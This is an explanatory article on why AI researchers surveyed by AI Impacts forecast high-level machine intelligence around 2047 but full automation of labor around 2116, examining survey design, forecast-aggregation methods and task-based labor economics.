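# The gap between forecasts of human-level machine intelligence and of full automation of labor

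## What did the surveys ask, and what did AI researchers answer?

Since 2016 AI Impacts, a research organization in Berkeley, California, has been asking AI researchers when machines will be able to outperform people at everything. One version of the question covers every task, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The other covers every occupation, which it calls full automation of labor (FAOL). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the combined forecast from the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, 69 years later.

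The two definitions describe almost the same event, which makes a gap of 69 years hard to understand. The 2016 and 2022 surveys found even wider gaps, so the difference was not an accident of one year's sample.

### Who took part

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The first three editions have produced forecast dates for both human-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor.

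| Edition | Researchers contacted | Replies | Response rate | Answers on HLMI | Answers on FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 259 | 97 |
| 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 461 | 202 |
| 2023 | 20,066 | 2,778 | 15% | 1,714 | 774 |

The 2023 response rate leaves out 1,607 email addresses that failed. The 2016 answer counts are from before any data cleaning, and their total slightly exceeds the number of replies.

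The organizers invited people from among those who had recently published at certain venues, rather than choosing them by reputation. For the first edition, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a population of all authors from the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The 2022 edition went to a random half of the authors from the same two conferences, because another survey was recruiting the other half. In 2023 the organizers added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and wrote to every author whose address they could find.

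AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot that offered $50 to about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another 1,000. Those offered money replied substantially more often, so the organizers extended the offer to everyone. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with strong views on AI risk in particular.

A response rate of 15% could bias the results, so the organizers compared 369 respondents with 589 people who had not replied. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the others. People with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%. Because respondents who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, a perfectly representative sample might have given a somewhat earlier year. But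 this kind of selection is unlikely to explain why one question gets a much later answer than the other, because respondents were randomly assigned to the two questions and selection should affect both groups alike.

### One question per person

The organizers showed each person only part of the survey to keep it short. Respondents all start with the same introduction, and at each stage they are randomly assigned their next question or version of a question, as Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). One of these random assignments sent people either to the HLMI question or to a block of questions about occupations that ends with FAOL. The two groups differ in size by design. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say in the preprint of the 2023 results, also titled *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, that they decided how many respondents to allot to each question based on factors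 such as its importance and the value of a larger sample.

The forecasts of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations came from different groups of researchers, and no respondent was asked to explain the apparent conflict. Because respondents were assigned at random, differences in temperament, specialty or nationality should largely cancel out in groups of 1,714 and 774, so a gap this large probably comes from the questions. The comparison is weaker for 2016, when fewer than a hundred people answered on FAOL.

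AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports one exception to the fresh draw. People who had taken the 2016 survey, or a related one that Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019, received the same questions again so that the organizers could track them over time.

Skipped questions are very unlikely to explain the gap. In 2023, an average of 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. The most-skipped question was in the occupations block and asked in how many years the job of AI researcher would be fully automatable, but about 90% of those who saw it still answered.

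### The two definitions

The core of the survey's definition of HLMI is that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." For full automation of labor (FAOL), the survey first defines an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. FAOL is then reached "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines to do the work better and at lower cost.

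Both definitions come with two instructions. Under the first, respondents leave aside any aspect of the work in which "being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member. Without this instruction, a respondent could reasonably answer "never" to either question, since some roles go to humans because they are human. The second is "Think feasibility, not adoption." Respondents are to estimate when machines could do the work, so HLMI and FAOL would count as having happened even if no one used the machines for it.

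Both definitions set demanding standards. A machine exactly as good as people at everything would meet neither, nor would one that beat everyone but cost more than the workers it replaced. HLMI stands for "high-level machine intelligence", but readers commonly take the H to mean "human", which makes the high standard easy to miss. But Grace and her colleagues wrote in 2017 that they had meant the definition to capture the widely discussed ideas of "human-level AI" and "general AI", and an appendix to the 2025 journal paper expands the abbreviation as "human-level machine intelligence".

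The 2016 team adapted its definition from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which defined HLMI as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The team made the definition stricter: it replaced "most" with "every", changed professions to tasks, and required the machine to be better and cheaper than human workers. It asked about occupations in a separate question.

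The separate FAOL question was meant to cover the same subject as the HLMI question. In the supplement to their paper, Grace and colleagues list three sets of questions for eliciting HLMI predictions "by different framings": a direct question, a question about the automatability of all human occupations, and questions about recent progress from which one could extrapolate. They call the FAOL question "logically similar" to the HLMI question, with more emphasis on the consequences for employment. On this design, the FAOL answers were a check on the HLMI answers, and broadly similar dates would have been reassuring.

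### Two formats for a date

Respondents gave their forecasts in one of two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, they said in how many years the event would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years format, they gave the probability that it would have happened within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For HLMI the last of these was 40 years, a mistake in an earlier edition that the organizers kept so that the results would stay comparable. Half of the respondents got each format, and each person used the same one throughout.

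Either way, each respondent's answers form three pairs of a year and a probability. The organizers fit a smooth curve to each person's three pairs and average the curves. The headline year is when the average curve reaches 50%.

The respondents' forecasts depended on the question format, although a perfectly consistent forecaster would give the same curve in both. In 2023 the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years ahead, and the fixed-years group put it 34 years ahead. The same pattern had appeared in 2016 and 2022. The organizers do not know which format is more accurate, so they combine the two with equal weight.

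The organizers split the respondents to both questions evenly between the formats, so the format cannot have caused the gap between HLMI and FAOL. But asking about the same event in a different format moved the answer by 17 years, so respondents were not simply reporting firm opinions. The gap between the answers about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL) is about four times as large.

### The dates

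The combined forecasts from the three editions are as follows.

| Edition | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2136 or 2138 | 75 or 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2016 survey has two dates for FAOL, probably because of rounding. The original paper puts FAOL 122 years ahead, in 2138, but its abstract gives 120 years, or 2136. The 2025 journal paper includes both dates, one in the text and the other in a table. The HLMI figure is always 45 years, or 2061.

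For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts first published an HLMI date of 2059, which became 2060 after minor changes to the code and data cleaning. It did not publish an FAOL date then because it had not yet analyzed those answers. It warned that the HLMI date was likely to be earlier than an overall estimate from the survey, because the FAOL answers had been much later in 2016. The page with these results still had no FAOL date when AI Impacts updated it in May 2023. The January 2024 preprint gives the date as 2164.

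The gap between answers to the two questions is much smaller at a probability of 10% than at 50%. At 10%, it was 11 years in 2016, 21 in 2022 and 10 in 2023.

The two dates have not moved together. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved more than 25 years later. Over the next fourteen months, which included the launch of ChatGPT, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48. If respondents to the two questions had the same event in mind, one would expect the dates to shift by similar amounts. Some of this movement is surely noise, as only 202 people answered the FAOL question in 2022. Grace and colleagues tested the change from 2022 to 2023 among respondents with the fixed-probabilities format, using averages that leave out extreme answers. By this measure, HLMI moved about 12 years closer, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly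 8 to 17 years. FAOL moved about 38 years closer, with an interval of 13 to 62, so the shift is real but its size is uncertain.

Inviting a wider pool of researchers in 2023 does not seem to have caused the fall. Forecasts by authors from the two original conferences differed from the newcomers' forecasts by about a quarter of a year for HLMI and about six years for FAOL.

The gap also appears within regions. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia put HLMI 30 years away and FAOL 104 years away, while those who had been undergraduates in North America put them 74 and 169 years away. The Asian group expected both much sooner, but its two answers were still 74 years apart. The exact figures deserve little weight because the 97 FAOL answers were divided among several regions, but the pattern makes it less likely that the overall gap comes from one unusual group.

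In the third of the original approaches, respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. The organizers extended each answer at a constant pace and got a median of 19 years from 2023, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This is weak evidence on which of the two dates to believe, because the answers concern separate research areas, and no particular number of areas has to reach human level before machines can do every task. Most respondents also said that progress had sped up during their careers, so assuming a constant pace should, if anything, overstate the time remaining.

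AI Impacts wrote in a summary of the 2023 survey that the HLMI and FAOL questions had, "as always", received very different answers. It is unknown whether the answers differed again in 2024. Grace wrote in the FAQ, which AI Impacts dates to October 31, 2025, that the 2024 survey results were "coming soon", but no forecast dates from that survey had been found by early December 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still relies on the 2023 survey and its HLMI date of 2047. The latest known pair of forecasts therefore reflects what researchers thought in October 2023, before three years of rapid progress in AI.

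### The organizers' verdict

Grace and her colleagues call the gap surprising, and in both the preprint and the journal paper they write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." They reason that an occupation can be thought of as a single complex task, a collection of tasks, or something closely tied to one of these. In each case, once machines can do every task, they can already do every occupation or will be able to soon, so FAOL should come at about the same time as HLMI or earlier.

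They add that if the two terms do refer to one event, the difference looks like a framing effect, in which a change in wording changed the answers. They allow that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than this explanation assumes. They also note that the two sets of questions differ in more than their definitions, and the preprint adds a few guesses about what respondents may have had in mind. The survey did not test these explanations against each other.

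## How are the headline years computed, and does the gap survive other methods?

The years 2047 and 2116 are calculated from respondents' answers; no respondent gave either year directly. Several steps in the calculation could have been done differently. The gap already appears in the raw answers, so it exists whichever method is used, but the choice of method has a large effect on how wide it looks.

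### From three answers to one year

Before fitting any curves to the 2023 data, Grace and colleagues removed 568 incomplete answers across all the survey's milestones. They removed another 555 that gave a milestone a lower probability of being reached by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible. When someone entered a calendar year instead of a number of years, they converted it, so 2033 became 10. They replaced "never" and "infinity" with 100,000,000 years.

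The organizers then fit a gamma distribution to each person's answers. Gamma distributions are a standard family of curves for waiting times, and each is defined by a shape, k, and a scale, θ. The probability density at t years from now is proportional to t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ). The cumulative distribution F(t) adds up that density over the next t years, so it starts at 0 and climbs towards 100%. For each respondent, the organizers choose the k and θ that minimize the sum of (p − F(t))² over the three pairs of time t and probability p.

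With n respondents, the average curve is

A(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n,

and the headline year is the one in which A(t) reaches 50%. AI Impacts describes this as the midpoint of an equal mixture of everyone's distributions. Put another way, if one picked a respondent at random and drew an arrival year from that person's curve, half of such draws would fall before the headline year.

The organizers average probabilities, not years, so the choice of 100,000,000 years to replace "never" has little effect on the result. An answer of "never" adds about 0% to the average for 2116 whether it is replaced with one million years or a hundred million. Grace and colleagues report that the exact value made no difference to their analysis.

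### A small example

Suppose only three people took the survey. Ann's curve reaches 50% after 10 years, Ben's after 40 and Cora's after 800. All three are gamma curves with shape 3 and differ only in scale. The last two columns give the mean and the median (the middle value) of the three probabilities.

| Years from now | Ann | Ben | Cora | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3% | 0% | 18% | 3% |
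| 20 | 90% | 15% | 0% | 35% | 15% |
| 40 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 80 | 100% | 90% | 0% | 63% | 90% |
| 400 | 100% | 100% | 15% | 72% | 100% |
| 800 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 83% | 100% |

Both methods put the 50% year 40 years away, but they differ at nearly every other probability. The mean reaches 20% after about 11 years, almost entirely because of Ann's forecast, while the median takes 23. The median reaches 80% after about 64 years, but the mean takes about 680, because Ann and Ben together can raise it to two thirds at most. The mean reaches 80% only when Cora's own probability reaches 40%.

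The agreement at 50% is also fragile. If Ben, one of the three forecasters, adopted Cora's curve, the headline would go from 40 years to about 520 using the mean, or 800 using the median.

### The gap in the raw answers

Tom Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, rewrote the survey's analysis code and tabulated the 2023 answers as respondents had typed them. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents gave the following numbers of years, with ranges covering the middle 70% of answers (15th to 85th percentile).

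| Chance of the event | HLMI, median | HLMI, middle 70% | FAOL, median | FAOL, middle 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 2 to 20 | 40 years | 10 to 100 |
| 50% | 20 years | 7 to 50 | 70 years | 20 to 200 |
| 90% | 50 years | 15 to 100 | 100 years | 35 to 500 |

Half of the HLMI group expected an even chance of HLMI within 20 years, but only about 15% of the FAOL group expected an even chance of FAOL that soon. The median FAOL answer was 70 years, which is later than at least 85% of the HLMI answers.

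In the fixed-years format, respondents gave probabilities.

| Years ahead | HLMI, median | HLMI, mean | HLMI, middle 70% | FAOL, median | FAOL, mean | FAOL, middle 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 0 to 50% | 0% | 6% | 0 to 10% |
| 20 | 30% | 35% | 4 to 75% | 2% | 12% | 0 to 30% |
| 40 | 50% | 55% | 10 to 95% | – | – | – |
| 50 | – | – | – | 10% | 25% | 0 to 60% |

At 20 years, the median probability was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. The longest horizon asked about was 40 years for HLMI and 50 years for FAOL. Even with the extra ten years, the median for FAOL was 10%, compared with 50% for HLMI.

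The raw answers from the first survey show a similar gap. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports a median of 40 years until a 50% chance of HLMI and 90 years for FAOL. Among respondents asked for the chance at fixed years, the median at 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL, a thousandfold difference. The 2016 FAOL sample was small, and the difference between 0.01% and, say, 1% may reflect little more than how people write down "almost certainly not". Still, the gap appears in the raw answers to both question formats, in surveys seven years apart.

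These figures are medians because a few extreme answers make the mean useless for this survey. In the 2023 fixed-probabilities group, the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years. If that group included about half of the 774 FAOL respondents, three people who wrote "never" would be enough to produce that mean.

### Why the gap grows with the probability

In the averaged 2023 forecasts, the gap depends heavily on the chosen probability. The 10% and 50% years below come from Grace and colleagues, and the 20% and 80% years come from Adamczewski, who reran their method. His rerun gives 2110 as the 50% year for FAOL, six years earlier than the published 2116.

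| Chance | HLMI | FAOL | Gap | FAOL wait as a multiple of HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years | 3.5 |
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 | 20 years | 3.5 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 | 733 years | 9.4 |

The last column counts from 2023. Up to a probability of 50%, the forecast wait for FAOL is roughly three and a half to four times the wait for HLMI, so much of the gap's growth from 10 years to 69 comes from applying a similar ratio to longer waits. The ratio falls outside that range at 80%.

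Among typical respondents, the gap does not widen with probability the way it does in the averaged forecasts. In the fixed-probabilities format, the medians for HLMI and FAOL differ by 35 years at a probability of 10% and by 50 years at both 50% and 90%. The contrast is sharpest at 10%, where the averaged forecasts are only 10 years apart.

A confident minority can bring a mean to 10% by itself. If one respondent in ten is sure that the event will happen by some year and the other nine give it no chance, the mean for that year is 10% and the median is 0%. The FAOL answers are fairly close to this. At 20 years, the mean probability of FAOL was 12% and the median was 2%. The mean must have passed 10% between 10 and 20 years, which fits the published figure of 14 years. The median did not reach 10% until year 50.

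Averaging pulls the early FAOL date forward by decades but barely changes the early HLMI date, because short waits were a common answer for HLMI. The averaged HLMI forecast reaches 10% after 4 years, and the median answer was 5. The fixed-years medians support this reading: the typical respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance in 10 years and FAOL a 10% chance in 50, a gap of 40 years. The narrow gap at 10% in the averaged forecasts is therefore not evidence that researchers nearly agree about the earliest plausible dates.

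At 80%, averaging pulls the year later instead, as it did with Cora. Once most people's curves are close to 100%, the mean can rise further only when the doubters' curves rise, so the 80% year for FAOL depends on when they do. That year is 2843, 820 years after the survey. In the fixed-probabilities group, 85% of respondents put a 90% chance of FAOL within 500 years, so 2843 is much later than most of them forecast.

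### Other curves and other averages

The gamma distribution could distort the results because it has two adjustable parameters and each respondent supplied three points. It can match any two of them but usually not all three. Adamczewski found that in those cases the least-squares method tended to match two points and miss the 10% or 90% answer badly. For example, one respondent thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave a probability of 99.98%. Adamczewski informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

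Squared differences cause the problem because they count a miss of five percentage points the same near 50% as near 99%, where five points can separate a small doubt from almost none. Adamczewski instead tried log loss, a measure of fit that penalizes misses near 99% more heavily. He also replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly, and tested other standard families such as the Weibull distribution.

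None of this changed the averaged forecasts much. Adamczewski writes that he does not fully understand why the effect is so small, though most of the original fits were acceptable and the errors may partly cancel. The flexible curves are his own proprietary design, but he published the fitted curves and the rest of the code, so others can check the result. AI Impacts plans to use the code for future editions.

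Changing how the forecasts are averaged has a larger effect. Adamczewski's preferred method takes the median of everyone's probabilities in each year. In every case he plotted, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it, as in the example with Ann, Ben and Cora. The median therefore gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones. His headline forecast merges the HLMI and FAOL answers, so it cannot be used to test the gap, but he also analyzed the two questions separately, with flexible curves and medians. The resulting 50% years were very similar to the published 2047 and 2116.

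The gap of about 70 years at 50% survives changing both the curve and the average, but the gap of over 700 years at 80% does not. Most individual FAOL curves are close to 100% by 2500, so the median passes 80% centuries before 2843.

Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median improves on the mean as "very low". He picked it because it gives the same answer whether one takes the median of the probabilities in each year or of the years at each probability. Statisticians have proposed many other ways to combine forecasts, and a prominent one is the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. With forecasts of 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%.

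The geometric mean of odds fails on the survey data because many of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single 0% makes the result 0%. Adamczewski could apply it only after capping the extremes. He found that the ordinary mean behaves roughly like a geometric mean of odds in which every probability below 10% counts as 10% and every probability above 90% counts as 90%. That cap is severe for a survey that asks directly about 10% and 90%. It affects FAOL more, because half the respondents gave FAOL a probability of 2% or less at 20 years. Using those small probabilities uncapped would probably make the early FAOL dates later and widen the gap at low probabilities.

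### Two camps on full automation

A mean of 50% can come from a group in which everyone gives even odds, or from one in which half are sure the event will have happened and half are sure it won't have. To see which was the case, Adamczewski plotted the spread of respondents' individual curves in particular years.

For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the FAOL curves are at very low probabilities, and a few are at high ones. For 2080 and 2100, they split into a big cluster near 0 and another near 1. By 2500, most are near 1, but a substantial minority are still much lower. The HLMI curves are also skewed, but they never divide as sharply.

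Because opinion falls into two clusters, 2116 is roughly the year at which the believers and the doubters balance, and relatively few respondents may themselves give FAOL an even chance by then. The split may also help explain why the FAOL date has changed so much between surveys. The 50% year depends on the relative size of the two groups, so a modest number of people switching groups can move it by decades, as Ben's switch did in the example. HLMI has more people in the middle, so its date should be steadier.

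Some of the split probably comes from how the survey asked the question. Of the FAOL respondents who saw fixed years, at least 85% gave a probability of 60% or less at 50 years (2073). Few of them can be in the cluster near 100% in 2080, only seven years later, so most of that cluster must come from the fixed-probabilities format, which generally produces earlier dates. Adamczewski suggests in a footnote that, since answers depend so much on the form of the question, one could call expert opinion unstable rather than divided.

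The published graphs can hide this disagreement. They show a 95% confidence band around the average curve, and in 2023 the band is thin. But the band measures only how precisely the survey estimated the average, which depends mostly on the number of respondents. According to Adamczewski, a band wide enough to contain 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole plot.

### Dates beyond the questions

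The HLMI date of 2047 is 24 years after the survey, well within the 10 to 40 years that the fixed-years question covered. The FAOL date of 2116 is 93 years after the survey, but the fixed-years question on FAOL went only to 50 years, where the average probability was just 25%. For half of the sample, the curves are therefore extrapolated after 2073.

The choice of curve can move the 50% year by decades. A respondent who gave the median answer at each step would put the chance of full automation of labor at 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma curve with a shape of 2 fits these answers almost perfectly and reaches 50% after about 158 years, in 2181. A log-normal curve, another common choice for waiting times, can pass through the last two answers and still give well under 1% at 10 years. It reaches 50% after about 229 years, in 2252. The answers don't favor either curve.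 At least 15% of this group answered 0% for all three dates, which constrains the curve even less because it is compatible with full automation in 60 years, in 6,000 or never.

The fixed-probabilities group, which is half of the sample, constrains the combined forecast more than the other half does. Its median answers were 70 years for a 50% chance and 100 years for a 90% chance, so a date 93 years away usually falls between two numbers that the respondent gave. Since changing the curve family also has little effect, a 50% date for FAOL sometime in the early 22nd century is a reasonable summary of the answers, but the exact year deserves little weight.

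The forecasts also assume that full automation will eventually happen, which no respondent had to accept. Every gamma curve eventually rises to 100%, as do the alternatives that Adamczewski tried. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that machines will never be able to do every occupation has a curve that levels off at 70%, which the method cannot represent. Replacing "never" with a very large number of years only postpones the event. This hardly matters at 50%, provided that the committed doubters are a minority, but it matters a great deal at 80%, because if slightly more than a fifth of respondents thought FAOL impossible, the true average across all respondents would never reach 80%.

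Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, took values from a fitted gamma distribution for its own comparison of forecasts. It similarly warns that it expects these values to misrepresent respondents' beliefs "in some important ways".

### How much of the gap depends on the method

The gap between the two forecasts is solidly in the direction of later dates for full automation of labor, and it amounts to decades even without a fitted curve, an average or an extrapolation. The simplest measure is the difference between the median answers for a 50% chance, which were 20 years for human-level machine intelligence and 70 years for full automation. Those answers come from only half of the sample, and from the question format that tends to produce earlier dates, but the other format shows a gap in the same direction that is at least as striking.

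The published gap of 69 years is less secure. It is larger than the 50 years between those medians, probably in large part because it includes the fixed-years group, most of whom put FAOL beyond the last date in their question. Adamczewski's version with medians gives nearly the same gap, but he also had to extrapolate that group's answers past that date. It is fair to say that the date by which researchers give FAOL a 50% chance is some 50 to 70 years after the equivalent date for HLMI.

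The gaps at other probabilities reflect the averaging more than the respondents' typical views. The gap is 10 years at a probability of 10% because a minority expect full automation early, and 733 years at 80% because a minority expect it extremely late or not at all. Any explanation of the gap therefore has to account for a difference of several decades between typical answers, at low probabilities as well as high ones, but not for full automation of labor taking another seven centuries.

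## Could machines do every task and still not every occupation?

If an occupation is only the set of tasks in it, full automation of labor (FAOL) cannot come after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so the forecasts of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL contradict each other. If occupations involve something besides tasks, a delay is possible, and the remaining question is how long it could plausibly last.

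### The last task and the last occupation

Give every task t a date d(t), the year in which machines first become able to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI arrives with the latest of these dates:

HLMI = max d(t), over all tasks t.

Treat an occupation o as a set of tasks S(o). Machines can do the whole occupation once they can do the last task in its set, and FAOL arrives with the last occupation:

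D(o) = max d(t), over the tasks t in S(o)

FAOL = max D(o), over all occupations o.

HLMI requires machines to do every task, including those in every occupation, so FAOL can't come later than HLMI. Suppose there are only three tasks, and machines overtake people at reading scans in 2030, stitching wounds in 2050 and solving crosswords in 2055. A surgeon reads scans and stitches wounds, so machines can do the surgeon's whole job in 2050. No occupation includes solving crosswords, so FAOL also comes in 2050, five years before HLMI.

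FAOL comes no later than HLMI in every possible future, so a consistent forecaster, even if unsure of the dates, must give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI of arriving by any given year. Averaging consistent forecasters' curves preserves this order, so the survey's FAOL curve should lie on or above its HLMI curve, but it lies below it at every published probability.

### Broad and narrow tasks

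Grace meant the word "task" to be very general, so that a whole occupation could count as one complicated task. In its account of the 2016 results, AI Impacts describes all occupations as "presumably a subset of all tasks" and says HLMI is "logically required to be after full automation of labor". In the definition of FAOL, "the task" that machines carry out is likewise the whole occupation.

People who got the HLMI question never saw that definition, and their question left "task" undefined. In everyday speech, a task is a piece of work with a recognizable end. The organizers use the word this way elsewhere in the survey, for things like folding laundry or assembling a LEGO set from instructions. A respondent who took "every task" to mean all work of that sort had a smaller achievement in mind than Grace did.

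Under the narrow reading, each occupation includes some work that is on no list of tasks. If machines master this remainder in year r(o), then D(o) is the later of r(o) and the latest task date. It is therefore logically possible for FAOL to follow HLMI by any number of years.

### How economists divide up a job

Labor economists have used something like the narrow sense for more than twenty years. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) traces their task-based approach to Autor, Levy and Murnane, who classified tasks as routine or non-routine and as cognitive or manual. They argued that automation replaces people in routine tasks and complements them in the rest. Restrepo's *Automation* (2023) reviews later models, in which capital replaces labor in a widening range of tasks.

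Estimates of automation risk fell sharply when researchers assessed tasks instead of whole occupations. Frey and Osborne had classed 47% of US employment as being at high risk of automation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked at the different tasks within each occupation and put the high-risk share at 9 to 14% across OECD countries. In the AI survey, by contrast, people asked about tasks expected automation sooner than people asked about occupations. Thinking in terms of tasks may make automation seem easier only when nobody has to list the tasks that are hard to automate.

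Most of this research now relies on O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations and their tasks. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) uses a version with 18,797 tasks. Researchers usually split a job into its O*NET tasks, judge which of them AI can do or assist with, and take a weighted average, as *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains. In the best-known example, *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language-model tool could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. They estimated that 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half exposed.

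These averages cannot show when either milestone will arrive, because both depend on when machines can do the last task. An occupation with 95% of its tasks exposed may take as long to automate fully as one with 5%. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, notes that task-based studies do not carefully separate full from partial automation. He also cites a 2018 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that most occupations include some tasks suited to machine learning but few could be fully automated with it.

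### Work that is hard to list

Critics of the approach doubt that any list of tasks captures a whole job. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out that Eloundou and colleagues shared this doubt, writing that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if the task breakdown misrepresents how people do most of the work in an occupation. Lund and colleagues say the lists leave out tacit knowledge, relationships and workflow, which they call the "connective tissue" between items. For example, a head nurse is responsible for noticing that something is wrong on the ward, but it would be hard to say when that task begins or ends.

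As evidence, they cite a replication by Yin and colleagues, who had three newer AI models score occupations with the 2023 rubric. Average exposure differed between models by a factor of 3.6, and the models disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental and physical work. The disagreement is a reason to distrust the scores for those jobs, but it is weaker evidence that the unlisted work is hard for machines, because a vague description would produce disagreement whether or not the work is hard.

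The wording of the HLMI question lets a respondent leave out such responsibilities, and this is the most plausible explanation for a delay of decades. A researcher could believe that machines will soon do anything a person can specify, but that working without a specification requires a breakthrough whose timing nobody can predict. Some of the FAOL answers fit this view. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name an occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable, and sorted the answers into O*NET's categories. The most common were computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, and the sciences, with 77, ahead of healthcare practitioners with 56 and management with 49. Deciding what to work on is a large part of research jobs. But AI researchers may also have named jobs like their own because they know how hard those jobs are.

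The task lists do cover some tacit knowledge, however. Schaal scored about 19,000 O*NET tasks on characteristics including how much tacit knowledge each requires. If a listed task cannot be done well without judgment, machines that do it better than people must have that judgment or something that works as well.

### Twenty linked steps

An occupation also requires combining tasks, switching between them and keeping small errors from ruining the result, so a machine can do well on each task and still often fail at the whole job. For example, if a job has 20 linked steps and a machine gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes the job correctly with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, assuming that errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result.

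This is not conclusive, because people make mistakes too, and HLMI requires machines to outperform people. A worker who gets each step right 97% of the time finishes the job correctly only 54% of the time. A machine that is more reliable at every step is also more reliable over the whole job, and its advantage grows with the number of steps.

The exception is when people recover from errors better than machines do. If the same worker notices and repairs two thirds of their slips before they do any damage, the worker's effective error rate falls from 3% to 1% per step, and they complete the job 82% of the time, compared with 67% for the machine. The machine is then worse at the job despite being better at every step in isolation. Under the broad reading, catching slips is one more task, so HLMI has not arrived until machines are better at that too. Under the narrow reading, a respondent could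 overlook this skill.

Even then, decades seem too long. To complete the whole job correctly 98% of the time, the machine would need to cut its error rate per step from one in fifty to about one in a thousand, which takes a little over four halvings. To fill 50 years, each halving would have to take more than 11 years, which would be an odd expectation for someone who gives HLMI an even chance within 20.

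Being accountable for a result is different from achieving it. A patient may want a person to blame, and a law may require a human signature. The survey's instructions on human advantages and adoption exclude both considerations.

### Scoring an occupation by its hardest activities

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs in which task qualities multiply, so that doing one task badly lowers the value of all the others. They conclude that the usual exposure scores, which average over tasks, overstate how many workers AI will displace from such jobs, and that displacement depends instead on where the bottlenecks are. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for those that remain, which raises the value of doing them well.

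Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, apply a weakest-link rule to 923 occupations. They start from 2,087 "detailed work activities", the smaller actions that make up O*NET's tasks. Four language models rate how feasible each activity is for AI and how much harm a failure could cause, and the two ratings give an automation score from 0 to 1. A task gets the score of its lowest-scoring activity. If four activities score 1 and the fifth scores 0, the task scores 0, whereas an average would give a misleading 0.8.

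Under this method, only 41 occupations, or 4.4%, score 0.6 or more, and about half score below 0.3. Data scientists score highest, at 0.71. But Gao and Huang take the minimum only within each task. To score an occupation, they average its task scores, weighted by importance. A strict version would also take the minimum across tasks, so a single task scoring 0 would reduce the whole occupation's score to 0.

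These scores are a poor guide to the survey's question because they partly measure adoption. Any activity in which a failure could injure or kill someone scores 0 no matter how capable the machine is, which helps explain why oral surgeons score 0. The scores also cover only the next one to three years. Still, the scoring rules imply that if every activity scored 1, every task and every occupation would too. The weakest-link rule makes occupations lag behind the average task, but never behind the last task to be automated. The same holds in the O-ring model, because if machines are better at every task in a job, the product of their qualities is higher too.

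### Costs, experience and comparison groups

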